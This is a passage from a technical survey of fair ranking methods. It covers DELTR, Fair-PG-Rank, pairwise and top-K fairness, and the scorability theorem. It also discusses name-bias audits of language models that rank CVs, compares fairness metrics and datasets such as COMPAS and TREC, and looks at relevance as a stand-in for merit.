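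$$P_s(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

It does this for both the training scores y and the model's predicted scores ŷ, and penalises the difference. DELTR adds a second penalty:

$$L = -\sum_i P_y(i) \log P_{\hat{y}}(i) + \gamma \max\left(0,\ \text{Exposure}(G_0) - \text{Exposure}(G_1)\right)^2$$

Here $G_1$ is the protected group, exposure is a group's average chance of being ranked first, and γ sets the weight of fairness. The penalty is zero whenever the protected group has at least as much exposure as the other group, so DELTR never pushes the protected group down.

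A model can reduce this penalty without making the displayed list fairer. The four gig workers' scores of 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 give them chances of 25.4%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.6%. The groups' average chances differ by only half a percentage point, even though the sorted list gives the blue workers four times as much attention as the red. If every score were ten times larger, the penalty would be about a hundred times larger, but the list would be the same. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the scores closer together, and only the accuracy term counteracts this.

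As with the exposure constraints in the last section, a ranking can satisfy the penalty by placing one strong member of a group high while the others stay near the bottom.

The penalty is tiny in long lists because nobody has much chance of coming first. This helps explain why Zehlike and colleagues needed values of γ between 3,000 and 50 million. They have no systematic way to choose γ.

Researchers tested DELTR on three datasets with five choices of protected group. For the expert search dataset, they ordered the training lists so that men came before women with the same expertise. A model trained with gender as a feature put all the women at the bottom, and a model trained without it performed best. Among the fairness methods, DELTR with a large γ came closest to the results of the model trained without gender.

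Removing the group label had the opposite effect on engineering students from public schools. They tended to get better university grades than private-school students with the same admission scores, perhaps because they had earned those scores despite worse teaching. A model given the type of school could adjust for this, so it was more accurate and more favourable to public-school students than a model without that information.

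Removing a group label can therefore make a ranking better or worse, depending on the kind of bias in the data. DELTR did reasonably well in both cases. In the test on women in engineering, giving women more exposure did reduce accuracy, but DELTR lost less than FA\*IR for a similar gain in exposure.

### Fair-PG-Rank: training the lottery itself

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, count exposure at every place and train a model that draws its lists at random. The model gives each candidate a score h, and a procedure called Plackett–Luce fills the list from the top. At each place it draws one of the remaining candidates, with chances calculated from their scores as in ListNet. The probability of an order r is

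$$\pi(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{h(r(i))}}{e^{h(r(i))} + \dots + e^{h(r(n))}}$$

The smaller the gaps between scores, the more random the lists are. With the gig workers' scores, the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 4.3%, barely more than the 1 in 24 (4.2%) it would have in a random shuffle. With scores of 92, 91, 90 and 89, its probability would be 31%.

Training maximises average utility minus λ times average unfairness:

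$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_q U(\pi|q) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_q D(\pi|q), \qquad D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Exposure}(G_i)}{M_i} - \frac{\text{Exposure}(G_j)}{M_j}\right)$$

N is the number of queries, and $G_i$ is the group with the higher average merit M. The penalty applies only when $G_i$ gets more exposure per point of merit than the other group.

There are too many possible orders to calculate these averages exactly, so Fair-PG-Rank samples lists from the current model, measures how useful and fair each one is, and adjusts the scores to make better lists more likely. This method, called a policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

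A ranker can bring D to zero by ordering candidates completely at random. Both groups then get equal average exposure, so the stronger group gets less exposure per point of merit than the weaker one, which D doesn't penalize. The utility term discourages this, but Singh and Joachims found that rankings became more random as they increased λ.

More usefully, the model also learned to rely less on a misleading feature. In the simulation, each candidate's relevance was the sum of two features, but the researchers replaced the second feature with zero for the minority. The higher λ was, the less Fair-PG-Rank relied on that feature. For comparison, the researchers estimated relevance with an ordinary regression and re-ranked the results to make exposure proportional to those estimates. The re-ranking made the lists less fair because the estimates were biased against the minority.

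DELTR hardly reduced unfairness in the same simulation. DELTR and the re-ranking method also failed on a German dataset of credit applicants grouped by gender, while Fair-PG-Rank could reduce the gap by giving up some nDCG. These tests used Singh and Joachims's own measure of unfairness, which Fair-PG-Rank optimises directly and DELTR does not. They also used recorded relevance as the measure of merit, so they don't show what happens when the training labels are biased.

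### Pairwise fairness: who wins a comparison

Large platforms rarely know the true relevance of every item, but they can observe what people click. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, a study of a live Google recommendation system, defined fairness through pairs. When a user clicks one of two relevant items, the model should be equally likely to have ranked the clicked item higher whichever group it belongs to:

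$$P(j \text{ above } j' \mid j \text{ clicked},\ s_j = 0,\ z_j = z) = P(j \text{ above } j' \mid j \text{ clicked},\ s_j = 1,\ z_j = z)$$

Here s is the group and z is what the user did after clicking, such as how long they stayed. Comparing items with the same z keeps clickbait from counting as much as something people valued.

Overall accuracy can hide unfairness between groups. Suppose one user clicks $A_1$ in the list $A_2, A_3, B_1, A_1, B_2, B_3$, and another clicks $B_1$ in the list $A_1, A_2, A_3, B_1, B_2, B_3$. In both lists, the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But $A_1$ ranks above two of the three items from group B, while $B_1$ ranks above none of the items from group A. The researchers therefore measure accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs between groups.

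To collect the data, they showed some users two randomly chosen items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one they clicked. They then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum L + |\text{Corr}(A, B)|, \quad A = (g_j - g_{j'})(y_j - y_{j'}), \quad B = (s_j - s_{j'})(y_j - y_{j'})$$

where g is the score the model sorts by and y is 1 for a clicked item and 0 otherwise. A is the clicked item's lead over the other, and B records the clicked item's group. If clicked items from one group tend to have larger leads, the correlation is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

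Beutel and colleagues tested this on a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of items. They couldn't use re-ranking because they knew the group of only a small percentage of items. When a pair had one item from each group, the original model's accuracy was 35.6% higher if the clicked item came from outside the sensitive group. The penalty cut this advantage to 2.6%, and overall user engagement stayed about the same in most live experiments. When both items came from the same group, which the penalty did not cover, the advantage rose from 14.9% to 16.7%.

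Part of the improvement came from ranking other items less accurately. A model can satisfy pairwise fairness by ranking the favoured group's items less accurately, and ordering every pair at random would satisfy it perfectly. The new model also ranked the sensitive group's items above others more often than users preferred them in the experiment. The team considered this a reasonable tradeoff for reaching the users who did want those items.

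Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the original problem. A model that predicts its group's average click rate for every item is correct on average for each group, yet it ranks every item in the more popular group above every item in the other.

Pairwise fairness also ignores where in the list a pair stands, so a mistake at places 90 and 91 counts as much as one at the top. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* raises this objection and restricts its penalty to the first K places. It compares the groups' exposure as DELTR does, but multiplies each candidate's exposure by a factor that is close to 1 if their score is well above the (K + 1)th highest score and close to 0 if it is well below. The factor changes gradually because a sudden cutoff would not show the program which way to move the scores during training. The penalty applies whichever group has the advantage, so it can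 also push a minority down.

In tests on film ratings, this method had a higher nDCG than the other methods tested at the same level of unfairness in the top 50, 100 and 200. The groups were film genres, such as horror and documentary, so the tests do not show how it would rank people.

### Scorability: why one score per candidate may not be enough

All these methods produce a model that scores each candidate from that candidate's own features. The top-K paper argues that building fairness into training achieves the best possible balance between quality and fairness, and that re-ranking cannot. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that such a model cannot always achieve the best balance, even with unlimited data.

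They measure unfairness in a list as the difference between the groups' average expected attention, where each candidate's attention is the weight of their place, $w_i$, times their relevance:

$$V = \left| \frac{1}{|G_a|} \sum_{i \in G_a} w_i\, \text{rel}_i - \frac{1}{|G_b|} \sum_{i \in G_b} w_i\, \text{rel}_i \right|$$

If a list has candidates from only one group, V is zero. The quality of a ranking σ for a search Q is then

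$$T_\alpha(\sigma, Q) = \alpha\, U(\sigma, Q) - (1 - \alpha)\, V(\sigma, Q)$$

where α is the importance of utility relative to fairness. The pair (U, V) is α-scorable if, for every pool of candidates and every probability distribution from which searches draw them, some scoring function satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[T_\alpha(\sigma_{\text{score}}, Q)\right] = \max_{\sigma_Q} \mathbb{E}_Q\left[T_\alpha(\sigma_Q, Q)\right]$$

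The ranker on the right can choose a different order for each search after seeing all the candidates in it. The scoring function on the left must be fixed before the searches arrive. It may use each candidate's exact relevance and group and may depend on the distribution of searches, so the definition favors scoring in these respects.

By the theorem, no α below 1 meets this condition if the weights of the places fall unevenly. The theorem applies unless the first and last weights add up to the same total as the second and second-last, and so on. It therefore applies to the logarithmic weights in the admissions example.

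Suppose, for example, that each search returns three equally suitable workers, each equally likely to be blue or red. Every order has the same utility, so only fairness matters. A scoring function can put all blue workers above all red ones, or the reverse.

| Order | Unfairness with one blue and two red | Unfairness with two blue and one red |
|---|---|---|
| Blue above red | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| Red above blue | 0.315 | 0.435 |
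| The worker whose group has one member goes in the middle | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The best order puts the only worker from a group in the middle, but a score based solely on a worker's own features cannot reflect whether that worker is the only one. Including the quarter of searches with only one group, average unfairness is 0.281 for either scoring function and 0.089 for the best ranker.

How much a candidate adds to unfairness depends on who else is in the list. Utility doesn't have this problem because it is a sum of separate contributions, and a candidate's relevance stays the same whoever else is listed.

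Randomness helps only partly. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each candidate's score and sorting. If both colours had the same distribution of scores, the three workers would appear in random order, and average unfairness would fall to 0.217. But because the draws are independent, any random scoring method must sometimes put a lone blue or lone red worker first. A ranker that uses the same method but reverses the groups in those cases lowers the gap from 0.435 to 0.315, so the random scoring method was not the best possible.

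This proof measures unfairness in each list and then averages the results. Fair-PG-Rank averages exposure over many lists before measuring unfairness, so a random order of three equally suitable workers counts as perfectly fair. The result for random scores therefore matters most when each list must be fair on its own, as with the applicants for a single job.

Ranking by fixed scores can lose more utility than fairness requires, even when fairness is measured across searches. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the most useful ranking had a utility of 13.36. Removing all unfairness across searches lowered this to 11.75 with the best scoring function, but only to 13.21 when the program could choose an order for each combination of candidates.

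### Re-ranking against trained scores

The theorem shows that scoring fails in some cases, but not how common those cases are. Singh and colleagues therefore compared a trained Plackett–Luce model with two re-ranking methods that use the whole list.

Like LinkedIn's DetGreedy, the greedy method fills the list from the top. At each place, it tries the best remaining candidate from each group and keeps the one that gives the higher $T_\alpha$ so far. Beam search does the same but keeps several unfinished lists, four in the version that worked best, so an early choice that looks slightly worse can still end up in the final list. Both methods are fast enough for long lists.

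The synthetic test had five types of candidate with relevance from 1 to 5, alternating between two groups. Each of the 50,000 searches drew eight candidates, few enough for the researchers to find the true optimum by checking every order. They also tried every order in which fixed scores could rank the five types. The Plackett–Luce model matched the best of these almost exactly, so poor training does not explain its shortfall. Greedy re-ranking was close to the optimum when α was above 0.5, and beam search stayed closer than greedy when fairness mattered more.

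The test on real records used lists of ten defendants from COMPAS, a questionable dataset for ranking. The groups were African American and Caucasian, and the COMPAS tool's 1-to-10 score for predicted violence served as relevance. The re-ranking methods used relevance estimated by gradient-boosted trees, which explained 79% of the variation in this score. Beam search balanced fairness and utility better than the Plackett–Luce model over most of the range, but the difference disappeared when only utility mattered.

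This comparison favours re-ranking somewhat, because the Plackett–Luce model was linear and boosted trees can learn patterns that a linear model cannot. Singh and colleagues describe the two models as equally powerful, which is hard to accept. The synthetic test does not have this imbalance.

Re-ranking has an advantage only if its relevance estimates are good enough. On film ratings, with popular and unpopular films as the groups, a linear model explained only 9% of the variation in ratings, and re-ranking performed about the same as the trained scores. With a model that explained 11%, re-ranking performed better. In the simulation by Singh and Joachims, biased estimates even made re-ranking harmful. A developer could use fair training to get better relevance estimates and then re-rank the list, although Singh and colleagues leave open what else a model should learn for this purpose.

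The theorem also doesn't cover every idea of fairness. Some methods require only that scores not reveal a candidate's group. That is a property of the scores themselves, and fair training may be able to achieve it with the best possible utility.

### Language models as rankers

Companies can also ask a large language model to judge applicants directly. If the model rates one CV at a time, it is a scoring function and the theorem's limits apply. If it reads all the CVs and returns a ranking, it can in principle take the whole list into account. However, its answer may then depend on the order of the CVs in the prompt, so a test for bias has to repeat the request with the CVs shuffled.

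Most recent studies give models identical CVs with different names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models this way in a Japanese setting and found that CVs with female names scored higher by an average of 0.16 points, or 0.22 standard deviations of the within-pair differences. If those differences follow a normal curve, a woman would rank above a man with the same CV about 59% of the time. This would be 65% for GPT-4o, which showed the strongest effect, and 53% for Llama 3.3, where the effect was not statistically significant. All five models are older than today's leading ones.

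Other studies have found bias in the same direction, which is the opposite of what many people would expect. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes earlier work in which language models used as rankers favoured queries associated with women and Europeans. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured names that were female, older, more popular and more stereotypically white. Its tests were artificial and don't show how much a name matters next to a full CV.

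A clear job description seems to reduce the effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a hiring audit from November, used ten sets of names associated with different groups and genders. It compared all 45 pairs of sets, once with a standard CV and once with three required qualifications removed. On average, the models showed little or no bias when they had a clear job description. But when asked to invent people in various occupations, the same models chose names unevenly and used names associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other names.

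An average can miss errors that go in both directions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. Changing the candidate's name barely affected the facts in a summary, but it subtly changed the praise and criticism, mostly in a small number of extreme cases and especially with open-source models. When another language model made hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. Nghiem and colleagues warn that ordinary fairness audits might not detect this.

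Names are only one source of bias. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) followed 12 model versions and found that they steadily improved at matching people to jobs, but bias related to educational background remained a significant obstacle to using them in hiring.

Better reasoning doesn't supply information that the text leaves out. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) used eight document attributes to compare re-ranking models that reason before answering and those that don't. Fairness varied strongly between attributes for both kinds of model. It was lower for geographical location, which the text often didn't mention, than for language, gender or age.

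Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* found that different prompts made the preferences stronger or weaker but did not change the overall pattern. Developers could add any of the penalties described above when they fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), but the penalties would have the same loopholes.

An employer can also re-rank a language model's list with a program such as FA\*IR, which can correct a consistent shortage of one group near the top. Re-ranking would not correct the instability that Nghiem and colleagues found, since a list can have the right share of each group and still misplace individual applicants because of their names.

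## How fairness is measured, and on which datasets

The experiments in the earlier sections measured fairness in different ways. Some counted a group's share of the top ten, some compared exposure, and some used the same formula that one of the competing methods optimises. A method can therefore do well in one paper and badly in another only because the researchers used different measures.

Two lists of ten equally qualified applicants, five women and five men, show the problem. List 1 has a woman first, then five men, then four women (W M M M M M W W W W). List 2 alternates, starting with a man (M W M W M W M W M W). The target share for women is half.

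### Six measures on ten places

In 2017 Yang and Stoyanovich proposed a family of measures that compare a group's share of each prefix with its share of the whole list. The simplest is the normalised discounted difference:

$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\left|\frac{w_k}{k} - p\right|$$

$w_k$ is the number of women in the first k places, and p is their share of the whole list. Z is the largest sum that any order of the same people could produce, so rND runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (the worst possible). The original version checks only every tenth place, which is useless for a list of ten, so the sum here runs over every place. In List 1 the gap is 0.5 at first place, zero at second, and 0.33 at sixth, where one of the first six people is a woman. The weighted gaps add up to 1.05. The worst order, with one group entirely above the other, gives 1.72, so rND is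 1.05/1.72, or 0.61.

Geyik and colleagues used two other measures at LinkedIn. Skew is the logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its target share:

$$\text{Skew}_a@k = \ln\frac{s_{a,k}}{p_a}$$

Women hold one of the top five places in List 1, so their skew is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and the men's is +0.47. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, here −0.92. It depends heavily on k, the number of top places counted. For the top ten it is zero, because those places include everyone.

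NDKL, the normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence, covers every prefix. The inner sum measures how far the groups' shares are from their targets, and Z′ is the sum of the weights:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z'}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\sum_a s_{a,k}\ln\frac{s_{a,k}}{p_a}$$

For List 1 this is 0.98/4.54, or 0.22.

Exposure difference subtracts the men's average exposure from the women's, and exposure ratio divides one by the other. With the logarithmic weights, the women in List 1 average 0.448 and the men 0.461. Pairwise statistical parity is calculated over all pairs of one woman and one man, as the share in which the woman ranks higher minus the share in which the man does. The first woman is above all five men and the other four are below all of them, so the woman ranks higher in 5 of the 25 pairs and the man in 20.

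| Measure | Fairest value | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rND | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| MinSkew, top five | 0 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| NDKL | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise parity | 0 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Exposure difference | 0 | −0.013 | −0.100 |
| Exposure ratio | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

List 2 is fairer by the first four measures and List 1 by the last two. In List 1 the woman in first place gets enough attention to make up for how little the four near the bottom get. An employer who interviews the top five would meet one woman from List 1 and two from List 2.

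The exposure gap also depends on the attention curve. If attention halves with each step down the list, the women in List 1 get 6% more exposure than the men instead of 3% less. In List 2, the women get half as much as the men.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. List 2 has the lowest rND and NDKL that any order of these ten people can have, and neither is zero because first place can go to only one group. Its rND of 0.39 is therefore the best possible result here, though on a scale from 0 to 1 it looks like moderate unfairness. First place alone accounts for 0.15 of List 2's NDKL of 0.16.

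### Where the measures break

In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) drew up thirteen properties that a measure of group fairness might need and checked eleven measures against them. Most had only a few of the properties. The three measures in Yang and Stoyanovich's family had only one, values that stay within fixed limits.

These three measures don't show which group is at a disadvantage. For example, rND is 1 whether all five women rank above all five men or below them. A variant that divides the number of protected candidates by the number of others also requires dividing by zero when a prefix contains only protected candidates. Yang and Stoyanovich set the ratio to zero in that case, which is also its value when the prefix contains no protected candidates.

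Small groups cause a more serious distortion. Suppose only two of the ten applicants are women. If both come last, the worst possible result for them, rND is only 0.44, but if both come first, it is 1. Exposure difference is also lopsided, at −0.20 when they come last and +0.45 when they come first. On nearly all the measures that Schumacher and colleagues plotted, scores were closer to fair when the minority was at the bottom than when the majority was. They advise caution with these measures where a minority already faces discrimination, although that is where people are most likely to want to use them.

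List length also changes the scale of the exposure difference. With two groups of equal size, one ranked entirely above the other, the difference is 0.27 in a list of ten but about 0.10 in a list of a hundred. An average over many searches is therefore more sensitive to the short lists.

Averaging exposure ratios across rankings can make equal treatment look biased. If one woman and one man take turns in first place, the ratio of her exposure to his is 1.58 half the time and 0.63 the other half. The average is 1.11, which seems to favour the woman. The difference in exposure averages to zero, as it should.

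Pairwise parity avoids all these problems when the list includes the whole pool. But, like the pairwise measure in the previous section, it doesn't account for where a pair appears in the list, and it doesn't apply when the system shows only part of the pool. Schumacher and colleagues do not expect any measure to have every property, and suggest choosing one based on what matters in the setting.

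Some measures also take relevance into account, such as the ratio of the groups' exposure per point of merit. Schumacher and colleagues tested four of these on rankings of Wikipedia articles by adding the same constant to every relevance score. For two of the five queries they plotted, this reversed the result from favouring the protected group to disfavouring it. Exposure per point of merit also stays the same when two members of one group trade places, so ranking the weakest women above the strongest would not affect it.

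### Missing groups, missing labels

Metric definitions tend to ignore gaps that occur in real search results, such as missing groups. MinSkew is minus infinity whenever a group is absent from the prefix, as women are from the first place in List 2. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) point out in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* that the ratio of one group's exposure to another's approaches infinity as the second group disappears from the results. If a group has no relevant items for a query, its exposure per point of merit may be infinite or undefined.

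Missing labels are at least as common. Raj and Ekstrand measured book recommendations for 5,000 GoodReads users, with women authors as the protected group, and the gender of some authors was unknown. A researcher can leave such books out after calculating how much attention each position in the list gets, or treat "unknown" as a third group. Neither option works well for Yang and Stoyanovich's family of measures. These measures treat a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair, and they depend on the worst possible order, which is hard to work out when some labels are missing. Raj and Ekstrand therefore left them out of the comparison.

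The remaining measures were applied to four recommendation algorithms and to 42 sets of rankings from a public competition, the TREC Fair Ranking Track. The measures put the systems in substantially different orders, and measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in the next. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner likewise noted that it was unclear whether the simplest measures of group advantage all captured the same thing.

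For single lists, Raj and Ekstrand recommend attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which compares each group's share of total attention with its target share. It can handle several groups, partial membership and any attention curve. Because it is so flexible, two studies can both report AWRF but measure different things. AWRF did poorly in the tests by Schumacher and colleagues, where it had only one of the properties tested, the same one as rND. Raj and Ekstrand valued measures that still work on messy data, while Schumacher and colleagues valued numbers that are easy to interpret.

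In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) later added an analysis of how sensitive the measures are to such settings, and concluded that fairness measurement still needed more work. One practical response is to report several measures together. Ranking Facts, a web application that Zehlike and colleagues describe, gives a ranking a "nutritional label" that includes proportional representation, a pairwise comparison and FA\*IR's test.

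### What the datasets treat as relevance

Measuring fairness also requires data, and researchers outside the large platforms rarely have real search logs. Zehlike and colleagues list 19 datasets from the papers in their survey. German Credit appears in four of those papers and COMPAS in three, and no other dataset appears in more than two. The table shows a selection of them.

| Dataset | Candidates | What counts as relevance |
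|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 people | Amount or duration of their credit |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | Predicted risk of reoffending |
| XING | 40 profiles per search | A formula based on education, experience and popularity |
| Airbnb | 10,201 listings | Guests' ratings and price |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | 15,675 patients | Number of trips for medical care |
| Semantic Scholar | About 9 million papers | Number of citations |
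| Forbes list | 400 richest Americans | Net worth |

Few of these datasets are lists that anyone would search. German Credit was made for classifying people's credit as good or bad. Ranking people by loan amount instead puts the biggest borrowers first, which is a poor way to tell who deserves a loan. The protected group also varies between papers, since some count people as young up to age 25 and others up to 35.

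COMPAS is worse, because it isn't clear whether being at the top is good or bad. The FA\*IR experiment put defendants with the lowest predicted risk first, so a high place was a benefit. The experiment by Singh and colleagues used predicted violence as relevance, so the defendants predicted to be most violent deserved the most attention. Both experiments used the same kind of fairness goal, although a group would want more exposure in the first list and less in the second. No court ranks defendants this way to allocate a limited number of places.

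Zehlike and colleagues say that papers seldom justify their choice of data beyond noting that the data were available and included scores. They consider COMPAS out of scope for methods that distribute opportunities, because it comes from legal decisions, where the fairness of the procedure matters most. Patro and colleagues question the "ecological validity" of such tests, meaning how well the results carry over to the settings where the methods would be used. For example, a low place on the Forbes list does not affect anyone's chances of getting a job interview.

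These datasets are still good enough to test whether an algorithm meets its constraints, how much utility it loses and how long it takes, since any list of scores would do. But these tests can't show whether the correction gives anyone a fairer chance, because nobody in the data was competing for attention.

Patro and colleagues call for better datasets that record the time of each rating and recommendation, the page layout, the related recommendations shown alongside, and whether users sorted the results themselves. They also want to know where the data came from and how uncertain the group labels are. Platforms have most of this information but little reason to release it, and European rules on collecting as little personal data as possible may prevent them from recording gender or race.

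### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offered a more realistic test from 2019 to 2022. Every team in its Fair Ranking Track received the same documents and queries, and the organisers scored the rankings the teams sent back.

In the first two years, the task was to rank academic papers so that different groups of authors received fair exposure. In 2019 the organisers did not tell the teams which groups they would use, so nobody could tune a system to one definition. The data grouped authors by attributes such as their country's economic development and their h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. In 2021 the track moved to Wikipedia articles in need of editing, and the aim was fair exposure for articles about different parts of the world. The 2022 track used a version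 of AWRF.

These tasks had two advantages over COMPAS: people do search for papers and for articles to edit, and a high rank benefits whoever wrote the paper. The track also asked for sequences of rankings for the same query, so a system could spread exposure over time.

The 2020 track used a measure called expected exposure loss. It starts from an ideal system that always puts more relevant documents higher and shuffles those that are equally relevant. If $\epsilon_i$ is the exposure that group i receives and $\epsilon_i^*$ is what it would receive from the ideal system, the loss is

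$$\text{EEL} = \sum_i (\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i^*)^2$$

Suppose two equally relevant papers come from different groups. A system that always shows them in the same order gives them exposures of 1 and 0.63, while the ideal system gives each 0.82. The loss is about 0.07, and because the relevance scores are already right, the system can reduce it only by varying the order, not by scoring more accurately.

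Visser (2022), in *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*, found this pattern in the 2020 data when she studied where two systems failed and tried to improve them. LambdaMART, a standard learning-to-rank method that gives the same list each time, did not benefit from being made more accurate. It benefited most from re-ranking for fairness. Advantage Controller, which already varied its lists to balance exposure, did benefit from better relevance estimates. This fits the earlier finding that the quality of the initial scores limits how good re-ranking can be.

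The track did not settle which method is best. When Raj and Ekstrand compared its submissions, the order of the systems depended on the measure. The 2020 data they used covered fewer than 200 queries per task, and Visser warns that the dataset is too small for her results to generalise. Some papers in the dataset also had no recorded author, so the system could not credit their exposure to anyone.

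### Would more datasets change the results?

Research on fair classification shows the risk of relying on a few popular datasets. Many papers use Adult (an American census dataset), COMPAS and German Credit. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists their known faults, including contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. Partly because so many papers rely on these three, Simson and colleagues collected 44 datasets in a package called FairGround.

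The study paired the datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 test scenarios. Each scenario compared an ordinary model with seven fairness methods on five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. LFR, the prototype method from the previous section, often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. In many cases a method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01.

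The team then tried to predict from a dataset's properties how well each method would work. How easily a model could guess the sensitive attribute from the other features mattered for all seven methods. Differences in the groups' rates of good outcomes were critical for some methods and almost irrelevant for others. Test results from two or three familiar datasets may therefore reflect the properties of those datasets.

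FairGround includes smaller collections chosen for variety, so researchers with limited computing power can still test a method under different conditions. But almost 60% of its datasets come from the United States. It also covers only classification, so its results don't show which ranking methods are best. Turning its datasets into rankings would again raise the problem of choosing an artificial relevance score.

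### Exact and greedy re-ranking compared

The amount of computation an algorithm needs is easier to test, because it depends less on what the scores mean. In *Optimal Fair Ranking*, Parletta and Napoli (2024) compared two ways of solving the constrained ranking problem that Celis and colleagues defined. The greedy method fills each place with the most useful candidate the limits allow. The exact method, dynamic programming, builds longer lists from shorter ones. If two unfinished lists contain the same number of candidates of each type, where a type is a combination of attributes such as "Asian woman", they leave the same options for the remaining places, so the program needs to keep only the better one.

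(The pseudocode in the paper follows only the best next step, which would make it greedy too. The measured running times fit the full method, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up.)

The exact method has to consider every possible set of counts. A list of 100 places has 5,151 such sets with two types, about 177,000 with three and 97 million with five. Doubling the length of the list makes the program take about 4 times as long with two types and 32 times as long with five. The size of the pool hardly affects the running time, because after sorting, the program can discard everyone except the best 100 of each type.

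Parletta and Napoli ran both methods on 3,251 chess players and on 4,494 images of workers from Google searches. They measured relevance by the players' official ratings and the images' positions in the search results. They capped each group's share of every prefix at its share of the pool, presumably rounding the number of places up, because otherwise no one could be ranked first.

| Data | Types | Result for a list of 100 |
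|---|---|---|
| Workers by gender | 2 | Greedy at least 100 times faster |
| Chess players by race | 3 | Greedy at least 100 times faster |
| Chess players by gender and race (white or not) | 4 | Greedy at least 100 times faster |
| Chess players by gender and race | 5 | Greedy about a million times faster |
| Workers by occupation | 94 | Greedy took about 0.2 seconds; the exact method could not run |

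The greedy lists were almost as useful as the best possible ones, even when players had two attributes each, a case the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover. With 94 occupations, the exact method would have needed far more memory than any computer has. So of the two, only the greedy method is practical for an operator with more than a few types of candidate.

The comparison left out the harder cases, which also include minimums or involve candidates with three or more attributes. Another weakness of the worker data is that their "relevance" comes from Google's own ranking, so a method that stays close to that order scores well even if the order was biased.

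### Which advantages last

In comparisons that measure fairness as well as speed, the setting of one parameter often matters as much as the choice of method. Zehlike and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehrotra and co-workers that used Spotify data on 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. The experiment aimed to choose playlists that users would like and that gave less popular artists a share of the attention. Choosing playlists for fairness alone lowered estimated user satisfaction by 35%, but giving fairness a weight of up to 20% did not lower it significantly.

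Of the three ways of combining the goals, setting a minimum relevance and choosing the fairest playlist above it kept users happiest but achieved the least fairness. Weighting the two goals, or choosing at random which one to follow, was better for the artists. Adapting the choice to each user gave the best balance, because some people want one particular artist and others will listen to almost anything. But these results were estimated from past listening records, and the experiment chose whole playlists instead of ordering the songs in them.

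The result of one comparison in the previous section also depended on a small change. Re-ranking beat trained scores on film ratings only with a slightly better model of relevance.

Some comparisons can't show which method is better. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of Fair-PG-Rank and DELTR, which define unfair exposure differently and address different kinds of bias. They recommend that researchers state the values behind each method and its intended setting before comparing the numbers.

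## When relevance scores or group labels are wrong

The methods compared in the last section mostly take each candidate's relevance score and group label as given. Platforms often estimate relevance from clicks and guess gender or race from a name or a photograph. Either estimate can be wrong, and a fairness correction that relies on a wrong estimate can fail or do harm.

### Relevance as a stand-in for merit

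Exposure-based methods usually equate merit with relevance. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) argue that researchers have done this mainly for convenience. Biega also co-wrote *Equity of Attention*, which equates the two. Search engineers developed relevance to show searchers useful results. A score learned from recruiters' clicks therefore reflects only what recruiters want, which is to see people who are qualified and likely to stay. It doesn't reflect job seekers' interest in being seen by employers who are likely to hire.

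Balagopalan and colleagues set out five conditions that a score should meet before anyone uses it to divide exposure. In the table, w is a candidate's true merit and r is the inferred score.

| Condition | What it requires | Test in their case study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More merit means a higher score: $w_i \ge w_j$ exactly when $r_i \ge r_j$ | Typical scores rise with true relevance | Met |
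| Consistency | Scores settle down with enough training | Scores converge on their final values | Met |
| Stability | Retraining with other random settings gives similar scores | Scores vary little over ten runs | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios are right: $r_i/r_j \approx w_i/w_j$ | Rank correlation with true relevance of at least 0.3; group ratios within 0.05 | Met for groups, failed for individuals |
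| Availability | Every candidate has a score, and the scores are distributed like merit | Statistical comparison of the two distributions | Failed |

The case study simulated users clicking on search results from three datasets of 50,000 items each. Two were artificial, with five grades of relevance and two groups of equal size. The third came from the 2021 TREC Fair Ranking Track and contained Wikipedia articles for one query, grouped by location. The simulated users showed position bias and sometimes clicked on irrelevant items. A ranking model then learned relevance from the clicks, with a standard correction for position bias.

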